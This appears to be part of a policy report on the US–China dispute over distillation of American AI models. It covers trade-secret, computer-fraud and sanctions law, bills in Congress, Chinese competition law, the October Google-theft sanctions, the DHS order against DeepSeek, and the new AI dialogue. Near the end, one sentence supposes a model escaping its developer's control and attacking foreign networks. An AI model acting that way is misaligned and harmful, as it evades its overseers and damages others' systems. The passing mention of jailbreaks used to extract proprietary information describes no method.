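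*Compulife v. Newman* gives the theory some support. Compulife let the public request life-insurance quotes one at a time from its database, and the defendants used a program to collect about 43 million of them. In 2020 an appeals court held that taking so many could be misappropriation even though each quote was public, and in 2024 it upheld a finding against the defendants. Anthropic could make a similar argument about the nearly 45 million exchanges it attributed to four companies. But the comparison is imperfect, because Compulife's defendants copied part of an existing database, while a distiller asks for new text and uses it to adjust a different model. Sokhansanj thinks a trade-secret claim is very unlikely to succeed on the facts the developers have described.

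The developers have a better argument on improper means. The statute lists "misrepresentation" as an improper means, and a false name or a disguised location is a misrepresentation. It excludes reverse engineering, so an accused company would argue that it had paid for a product and studied how it behaved. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* argues that this defence fails if the distiller accepted a term against distillation and knowingly broke it. That is plausible, but information that is not secret does not become a trade secret because someone lied to obtain it.

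Sokhansanj concedes that the case would be different if distillers had obtained complete hidden chains of thought or the probabilities of individual tokens, but he saw no evidence of this in July. The White House said in an April memo, quoted by Uren, that distillers used jailbreaks "to expose proprietary information", but it didn't specify what information. The reconstructed reasoning that Anthropic described in February would not count as an original hidden chain of thought. The trade-secret litigator Sarah Tishler says in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas* that courts have not explicitly decided whether distillation violates the 2016 act.

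### Computer fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization, or to exceed authorized access, and obtain information. A company can also sue under the act, but it usually has to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in return for money, which broke his department's rules. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because he was entitled to use the database. By the same reasoning, a customer with a valid Claude account does not exceed authorized access by training a model on Claude's answers.

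The bans on Chinese customers are more promising for the developers, because they restrict who may access their services. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court found a company liable for continuing to collect data after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its network address. Sokhansanj also cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had entered other people's credentials on a public state website. The strongest distillation case would be against a company that knew Anthropic had banned it and returned under another name.

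A distiller would argue that the accounts were genuine, because Anthropic issued the passwords, accepted payment and returned the answers. It would say that giving a false name at registration only breached a contract. *Van Buren* left open whether restrictions written only in a contract can make access unauthorized. Resellers that keep replacing banned accounts probably face more legal risk than the laboratories that buy from them. Even so, Sokhansanj thinks the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is a better route than trade-secret law, and the act punishes the deception that the agencies complain about.

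### What PAIPA requires

The government can impose penalties without winning any of these cases. It can add a company to the Entity List for activities contrary to national security or foreign policy, whether or not they broke a law. But if it wants to punish theft specifically, the obvious tool is the *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022*, known as PAIPA, which took effect in January 2023. Before imposing sanctions, the President must identify a foreign person in a report to Congress. For a company accused of taking secrets itself, the report must find that:

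- it engaged in, or benefited from, "significant theft of trade secrets" belonging to Americans;
- it did so knowingly, which includes cases where it should have known;
- the theft happened on or after 5 January 2023;
- the theft contributed materially to a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability, or is reasonably likely to cause one.

The President must then choose at least five of 12 sanctions, which range from freezing property to banning American investment, unless he decides a waiver is in the national interest. The report must also name the company's chief executive and directors if they are foreign, and the law prescribes asset freezes and visa bans for them. Using PAIPA against Alibaba would therefore be a major step. The sanctions authority expires in January 2030.

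Distillation could meet most of the test fairly easily. The alleged campaigns are recent enough, companies that used disguised accounts presumably knew what they were doing, and the three agencies have described a threat to national security. The trade secret requirement is the hardest part to meet, because PAIPA uses the definition from the same statute that makes civil claims difficult.

The President can impose PAIPA sanctions without a conviction or judgment, however, and can put the evidence in a classified annex. A sanctioned company could sue, but American courts tend to defer to the executive on national security. So the administration could probably impose sanctions on a theory that would fail in an ordinary trade-secret trial. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the think tank IAPS, recommends considering such sanctions. The State Department's use of PAIPA in October is a poor precedent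 because a jury had already convicted a man of stealing Google's confidential files, according to Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026*.

### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill the gaps:

| Bill | Introduced in 2026 | What it would do | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 | 15 April | Identify distillers publicly and authorize sanctions | House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 on 22 April |
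| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | 23 July | Let AI developers share more information about attacks | Introduced in both chambers |
| S. 5252, Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act of 2026 | 5 August | Identify distillers publicly and authorize export controls and financial sanctions | Referred to the Senate Banking Committee on 5 August |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | October | Have a federal standards agency write voluntary guidance against distillation attacks | Sponsors released it in October |

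H.R. 8283 would avoid the trade-secret problem. As introduced, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorized extraction of a closed American model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The querying must also do at least one of three things: get around access controls, use fraudulent credentials, or break terms that forbid such training. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and coordination of the requests, or from how their timing matched another model's development.

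A breach of a company's terms could therefore be enough for sanctions, even if the customer used its real name. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026), which otherwise supports the legislation, calls this definition too broad. The bill partly supports the Commerce Ministry's complaint that Washington is endorsing private companies' terms. It also applies only to foreigners, so a French start-up that broke OpenAI's terms by training a model on GPT's answers could count as an "entity of concern", while an American one would not.

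The Secretary of State would have 180 days to determine who had carried out such attacks, and would publish a list of them. The President could then choose to freeze the assets of the companies identified. A committee of officials would also vote on adding companies to the Entity List, but only for attacks that took place after the first assessment was complete. The six companies could therefore have their assets frozen over the campaigns in September's advisory, but those campaigns would not trigger a vote.

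The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated the bill's cost at $35 million through 2031. Just Security said Congress might attach the bill to the annual defence authorization. The bill had apparently not become law by 15 November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged Congress to pass it.

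The BLADE Act is a close Senate counterpart. The official record of the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* lists two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, including Tim Scott, who chairs the committee that now has the bill. Senator Bill Hagerty's *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026) calls the conduct "stealing", but the sanctions would not require proof of trade secret theft.

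The other two bills are about defence. Senator Jim Banks' *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) and Representative George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides and Latta, Sens. Schiff and Banks Introduce Bipartisan Bill* present the Collaboration Act as a way for developers to coordinate their responses. According to Johnson's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026), the AI Cyber Defense Act would first require the National Institute of Standards and Technology to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among open models. If Congress needs to ask for a definition, that gives some support to the Chinese claim that the law is unclear.

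### Chinese law and the geographic bans

Chinese copyright law would help the American developers no more than American law does. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that copyright protected an AI-generated image because the user had made creative choices in the prompts and settings. It treated the user, not the company that made the model, as the author. If a Chinese court applied the same reasoning to text, the distiller might own the answers it had collected.

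Unfair-competition law poses a greater risk to the accused companies. Chinese courts have used it against businesses that take a rival's data. In 2016, for example, a Beijing court ruled against the networking app Maimai for taking user data from the social network Weibo. Since October 2025, Article 13 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law has expressly forbidden businesses to use fraud or get around technical controls to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds, if this harms the other business and disrupts competition. The agencies accuse the companies of very similar conduct.

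An accused company would have good defences. It could argue that Claude's answers are not data Anthropic "holds", because Claude writes them on request. It could also argue that a company that refuses to sell in China has no market position there to lose. But the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique would not be a defence to a claim under Article 13, which concerns how a company gets the data.

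The ministry's complaint about geographic bans resembles a claim under China's Anti-Monopoly Law. Article 22 forbids dominant companies from refusing to trade or imposing unreasonable conditions without a valid reason. The law also covers conduct abroad that restricts competition in China. The best Chinese argument is that a few American companies control access to the most capable models and exclude customers because of their owners' nationality, largely regardless of how each customer behaves.

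But a monopoly case would first require proof of dominance. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with each other and with Google, and officially sell nothing in China. The Commerce Ministry said in July that Chinese models had taken the lead in some skills, which could make dominance harder to prove. The developers could also cite national security as a reason for the bans, and Chinese regulators must approve generative AI services before companies offer them to the public. China's market regulator, not the Commerce Ministry, would decide the case.

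American antitrust law offers the Chinese companies less help, because US courts rarely force a business to deal with a competitor. Guan, in *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation*, calls antitrust principles "potentially decisive" for distillation but says courts have barely developed them.

### The double-standard argument

Many writers, artists and news organizations have sued American AI companies over the works they used for training. The companies' main defence is fair use. In June 2025 a federal judge accepted it for Anthropic's training on books, finding the use highly transformative. If a company may train a model on copyrighted books without asking, it seems odd to forbid another company to train on answers that have no copyright. According to Sokhansanj, Elon Musk has testified that his company xAI did at least some distillation of OpenAI's models, and that AI companies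 generally distil one another's models.

The US replies that it objects to evading access controls, which is different from reading public pages. Courts have drawn a similar line. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), an appeals court found that collecting public profiles probably did not violate the computer-fraud law, because no access controls protected them. Later that year, a lower court held that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's terms, partly through contractors who used fake accounts. According to The Next Web, the distinction is narrower than Washington suggests.

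The law doesn't always favour the American companies. The judge who approved Anthropic's training on books refused to excuse the pirated copies it had downloaded for its library, so how Anthropic obtained the books also mattered. In June 2025 the discussion site Reddit sued Anthropic, alleging that it had collected users' posts for training against Reddit's terms, and had continued after saying it had stopped. Anthropic disputed the claims. If a court ruled that MiniMax had wronged Anthropic by harvesting text against Anthropic's terms, Reddit could cite the decision against Anthropic.

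## September to December 2026: what each government did next

Xi Jinping visited the United States from 23 to 25 September as planned, and the two governments kept talking about AI despite their quarrel over distillation. Their negotiators held a first round of AI talks shortly before Xi arrived, and the presidents agreed on another for November. Within two days in October, Washington made public two measures against Chinese companies. The State Department sanctioned five companies and investment funds over secrets stolen from Google, and the Department of Homeland Security published an order removing DeepSeek's products from civilian agencies. Neither department gave distillation as its reason. China's Commerce Ministry objected to both measures, with a milder warning than the one it had issued in September.

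### The first AI talks

On 7 September a White House official had denied that any AI meeting was planned for the middle of the month. This may have been literally true, because the AI talks took place inside a trade negotiation. The two countries' economic and trade teams met in New York for their eighth round of consultations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that they had discussed AI. Three days later He Yadong, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson, described this as the first AI dialogue held under the trade-consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). (It was the first only in that sense, since officials from the two countries had also met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI risks.)

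He went through the trade topics one by one, including tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and an extension of the trade truce. On AI he said only that the dialogue had taken place, so it is unclear whether the negotiators discussed distillation, though they had an obvious opportunity. The people involved were roughly the right ones to settle which ways of collecting a model's outputs are acceptable, if the two governments wanted to. The Commerce Ministry had threatened the countermeasures and would impose many of them. Treasury Secretary Bessent, who had threatened the sanctions, announced the results of the trade talks for the American side.

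The disadvantage of this arrangement is that negotiators have to divide their attention between AI, soybeans and tariffs, and either side can hold up progress on AI to get something else. The talks Bessent described in May, on keeping dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists, would arguably be less exposed to such bargaining if they were held separately.

### What the presidents agreed

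According to the Chinese account of the summit, Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026), Trump and Xi agreed to establish a dialogue about "AI-related risks and benefits", with the next round in November, and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The phrase "next round" suggests that Beijing counted the New York talks as the first round, although the presidents were only now formally establishing the dialogue.

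The eight outcomes do not include distillation, access to American models or penalties on Chinese AI companies. The presidents may have discussed these subjects privately, but they announced no agreement that would stop Washington from imposing sanctions or commit Beijing to act against resellers. Beijing could now cite a jointly agreed AI dialogue, but, as in May, it had no published American promise to leave Chinese AI companies alone.

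The two governments brought their descriptions of the relationship closer together. The September release combines China's "strategic stability" with the White House's "fairness and reciprocity" from May, and adds "respect".

The two governments did not fully agree on what to call the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the presidents had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), for Axios, reported that the White House accordingly named the new forum the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Xinhua's account of the agreement refers to artificial intelligence throughout, and China's Commerce Ministry was still calling the forum an AI dialogue in October.

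The American name is misleading, because the Trump administration seems to use "superintelligence" for AI in general, while AI researchers normally use it for a system far more capable than any human. According to Mr. Sanctions, a website that tracks new sanctions, the State Department applied the term in October to technology that an engineer had stolen from Google in 2022 and 2023. A dialogue on superintelligence in the researchers' sense would be about future dangers and have little to do with how Moonshot trained Kimi K3. Since the administration seems to use the word more broadly, the name is weak evidence of whether distillation is on the agenda.

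Hunnicutt and Brunnstrom (2026), in *Trump, Xi wrap up summit with tea and tour of US archives*, reported for Reuters that the Trump-Xi summit had showcased personal diplomacy rather than big breakthroughs in economic relations. The Associated Press considered a two-month extension of the trade truce the biggest policy announcement, according to JC Post's *Takeaways from Trump-Xi summit* (2026). The extension would move the truce's expiry from 10 November 2026 to about 10 January 2027.

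The extension matters for the distillation dispute because under the truce China suspended its main restrictions on rare earth exports, its most damaging potential penalty. Xinhua said the extension covered what the two sides had achieved in earlier talks in Kuala Lumpur, so it probably covers the rare-earth suspension too. If so, China could not reimpose those restrictions over AI before January without breaking a truce it had just renewed.

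But the truce was strained. Bessent said that China was buying the 25 million tons of soybeans it had promised but was behind on a pledge to buy $17 billion of other farm goods, according to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026). US officials also complained that deliveries of rare earths were falling short. Because the truce had been extended by only two months, both governments would soon be bargaining again, and a US penalty on a large company such as Alibaba could easily become part of the negotiations.

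China kept promoting the AI dialogue after Xi went home. On 28 September it called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). The next day, Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported a similar statement by a Chinese spokesperson.

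### The Google case and the October sanctions

The sanctions of 19 October arose from a much more conventional theft. Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer for its supercomputing data centres. Over about a year starting in May 2022, Ding copied more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account, according to InternetUA's *США запровадили санкції проти п’яти китайських компаній через викрадення ШІ-технологій Google* (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. The files described the chips, computing systems and networking equipment that Google uses to train and run large AI models.

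While still working for Google, Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) reports prosecutors' claim that Ding told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Less than two weeks before resigning in December 2023, he downloaded the stolen material to his own computer. He bought a one-way ticket to Beijing, but the FBI arrested him in March 2024.

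In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, Nasz Dziennik's *USA* (2026) reports. The judge later threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood, and in early September the court sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison and ordered him to pay about $198,000 in compensation, according to InternetUA. He is appealing, MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports.

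The espionage ruling gives some idea of how much evidence an American court requires to connect a theft with the Chinese state. Prosecutors had shown that Ding applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's city government and wrote of helping China acquire internationally competitive computing power, but the judge did not think this was enough. The three security agencies' claim that Beijing "likely" knew about distillation concerned officials' knowledge rather than one man's intentions, and an intelligence assessment doesn't have to meet a criminal court's standard. Even so, the agencies published less evidence of a government connection for the six companies than prosecutors had for Ding.

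In October the State Department sanctioned the Beijing venture-capital firm MiraclePlus, three investment entities connected with it, and Zhisuan under PAIPA, the law against significant theft of trade secrets. It had first used the law in February, against a Russian national and two companies that it linked to secrets stolen from an American business, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

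The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, published the restrictions in OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026). The entries for the MiraclePlus funds impose five:

- a freeze on the fund's property under US jurisdiction, and a ban on transactions with it other than importing goods;
- a ban on American banks lending it more than $10 million in any 12 months, subject to an exception;
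- a ban on foreign-exchange transactions in which it has an interest, if they come under US jurisdiction;
- a ban on bank transfers and payments that involve it, again within US jurisdiction;
- a ban on Americans investing in significant amounts of its shares or debt.

The law requires at least five sanctions, but the property freeze alone covers most of what the other four forbid. The Treasury allowed businesses to wind down certain existing transactions until 19 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026).

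Ding copied files that Google kept secret, so these sanctions are not a precedent for treating distillation as theft. Prokerala's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) used the word "theft", which American officials also apply to distillation, so a casual reader could easily confuse distillation with copying secret files.

However, the treatment of MiraclePlus may worry investors in the Chinese laboratories. According to Prokerala, the State Department explained it by saying that Ding applied to MiraclePlus's start-up programme, claimed experience with Google's internal technology, and received seed money in exchange for a stake in his company. Any former Google engineer could truthfully claim such experience, so the claim does not show that MiraclePlus knew about the stolen files, although the government may have other evidence. PAIPA also covers those who benefit from a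 theft, so if Washington sanctioned Moonshot or MiniMax under it, their investors could be at risk too.

### The order against DeepSeek

DHS published the DeepSeek order on 20 October, but the order is dated 24 July, as Nagle (2026) pointed out in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*. The department filed the public notice 87 days after that date, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026). The delay kept the order out of public view through the trade talks and Xi's visit, though the cause may simply have been slow paperwork.

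The DeepSeek order comes from a procedure for removing risky suppliers from government. In 2018 Congress created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, which reviews public and non-public information about a supplier and recommends whether to exclude it. The Department of Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, while the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence decide for their own parts of the government, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). Because the council had to make its recommendation first, its review of DeepSeek probably began well before Kratsios accused Moonshot on 22 July.

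Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin ordered civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates immediately, and to remove the companies' products from their computer systems or ask for an exception, according to the official notice quoted in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The order also covers other companies' products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". It does not cover national security systems, though a law passed in December 2025 had already restricted DeepSeek's use on some of those. Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek, as The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes.

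Agencies had 60 days to request an exception from CISA and had to give a "compelling justification", such as the loss of a critical function. If the 60 days started on 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public learned of the order.

DHS justified the order by citing the risk to government data. It wrote that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives intelligence services extensive access to private companies' infrastructure, and that prompts typed by American officials or contractors could end up there. It also cited outside research that had found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app. The July order predates the September advisory, and Bot Mutiny's detailed account of the stated risks does not mention distillation.

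The data argument is strong for DeepSeek's own app and API, which send prompts to the company, but weaker for the open-weight models. A contractor that downloads R1 and runs it on an isolated server sends nothing to China. For such cases, DHS also argued that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". This is a possibility rather than a finding, but an agency handling sensitive records may reasonably want to avoid the risk.

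The rule on other companies' products will probably cause more work than the ban on DeepSeek. An American software vendor that has put a DeepSeek model inside a product for summarizing documents or answering customers now has to remove the model or lose its civilian government business. The rule is less clear about models that were only trained on DeepSeek's output. Nvidia trained its Llama-Nemotron models partly on R1's answers, and a very broad reading of "developed using DeepSeek implementations" could include them. DHS more likely meant products that run DeepSeek's models, since none of its stated concerns about servers or user data apply to Nvidia's models.

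DeepSeek does not lose much directly, because civilian agencies were probably not major customers and it gives away the models that vendors build on. The damage to its reputation may be more serious. Vendors often sell the same software to governments and companies, and some may find it simpler to drop DeepSeek everywhere than to maintain two versions.

### The Commerce Ministry's reply on 20 October

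China's Foreign Ministry again responded first. Spokesperson Mao Ning said Beijing opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" and would resolutely protect Chinese companies' rights, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites TechCrunch. The Commerce Ministry responded to both American measures in a statement Xinhua published just before midnight on 20 October.

The Commerce Ministry focused mostly on the DeepSeek order. It called the order discriminatory and an abuse of "administrative means to suppress Chinese enterprises", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). It also said Chinese AI companies obey the laws of the countries where they operate. Xinhua reported no response to the specific points about DeepSeek's servers or the vulnerabilities in its app. The objection to overstretching national security is less persuasive because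 the ministry opened an investigation in August into whether software in foreign printers and copiers threatens China's national security.

The ministry treated the sanctions more briefly, calling them a "malicious act" and putting "theft of trade secrets" in quotation marks. Those quotation marks are harder to defend than the ones it had put around "industrial-scale" distillation in September, because a jury had convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets. English-language coverage emphasised the sanctions instead. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), an Associated Press report, led with them.

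In one sentence of its statement, the ministry attributed the rapid progress of Chinese AI companies to long-term basic research and sustained investment. This sounds like a reply to the security agencies' claim that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy, as it had little to do with DHS's worries about data.

The ministry then urged Washington to revoke the restrictions and "make good use of the China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism". It said it would watch developments and take "all necessary measures" to protect the country and its companies, but announced no penalty.

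This warning was closer to July's than to September's. In July the ministry had also promised "all necessary measures", whereas in September it said China would certainly take countermeasures. Xinhua's English text is a translation, and such translations had blurred differences before, but Xinhua would probably have written "countermeasures" if the ministry had used the word *fanzhi*, as it did in September. The statement was also softer than June's. The ministry again demanded that Washington revoke its restrictions, but this time it did not threaten countermeasures if Washington refused.

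### Had Washington met China's condition?

Neither October measure meets the September condition as written, which was American action against Chinese AI companies in the name of fighting distillation:

| | Sanctions of 19 October | DeepSeek order |
|---|---|---|
| Did the US government act? | Yes | Yes |
| Did it act after China's warning? | Yes | No, the order is dated 47 days earlier |
| Was the target a Chinese AI company? | Zhisuan was; the other four are an investor and related entities | Yes, and one of the six in the advisory |
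| Did Washington give distillation as the reason? | No, it cited the theft of Google's files | No, it cited risks to government data |

The ministry could have stretched its condition to cover the DeepSeek order by saying that data security was a cover for punishing distillation. DeepSeek comes first in the advisory's list of accused companies, CISA co-wrote the advisory and handles exceptions to the order, and the order became public only six weeks after the advisory. The ministry did refer to "so-called national security concerns", but it did not connect the order with distillation or mention its September threat. It therefore seems to have applied its condition fairly literally, at least on that day.

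The ministry's July warning covered any action causing substantive harm to China's interests. In October the ministry said that the DeepSeek order "severely harms" the rights and interests of Chinese companies and that the sanctions had "seriously harmed" them too. By its own account, the July condition had more or less been met, but the ministry only repeated the July promise.

China had good reasons to be patient. The direct damage was small, the truce had just been extended, and the next round of AI talks was due in a few weeks. China was also about to host the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November, which Trump had said he intended to attend, and Xi intended to go to the G20 summit in the US in December. A new round of penalties could have disrupted these plans.

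China would also have achieved little by retaliating in kind and removing American AI models from its government offices, since OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in the country.

The ministry had not necessarily ruled out retaliation. It could add the DeepSeek order to a list of grievances and respond to several at once, as it had done with its August package.

### The AI dialogue in November

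On 11 November Bessent said that the United States and China had launched a new dialogue on AI, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency. It sounds as though the two sides had just met, but officials had by then announced the dialogue in several different ways:

| Date | Source of the announcement | What they announced |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May | China's Foreign Ministry | The presidents had agreed to hold an AI dialogue |
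| 24 September | China's Commerce Ministry | The two sides had held their first AI dialogue, within the trade talks |
| 26 September | Release carried by Xinhua | The presidents had agreed to establish the dialogue, with the next round in November |
| 26 September | White House | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November |
| 11 November | Bessent | The two countries had launched a new AI dialogue |

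Bessent was probably describing the new arrangement rather than a second meeting, because six days later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still called the November talks "due". He expected those talks to cover the safety of advanced AI, which is close to the subject he had proposed in May. Neither that topic nor the September agreement on risks and benefits obviously includes distillation.

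The incident channel was also unfinished. Bessent said that either country should be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its own models. That could help if, for example, a model escaped its developer's control and began attacking foreign networks. But EconoTimes reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, how serious an incident had to be to warrant a warning, or what the other country should do after receiving one.

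The channel also seems unsuited to complaints about distillation. Bessent described it as a way for a government to warn about its own country's models. When Anthropic finds thousands of fraudulent accounts, the United States is complaining about what Chinese companies have done, and Beijing rejects the charge. The two governments would need to agree on what counts as an offence before an alert about distillation could lead to anything, and they had not done so in Chengdu in July or in the agreements they announced in September.
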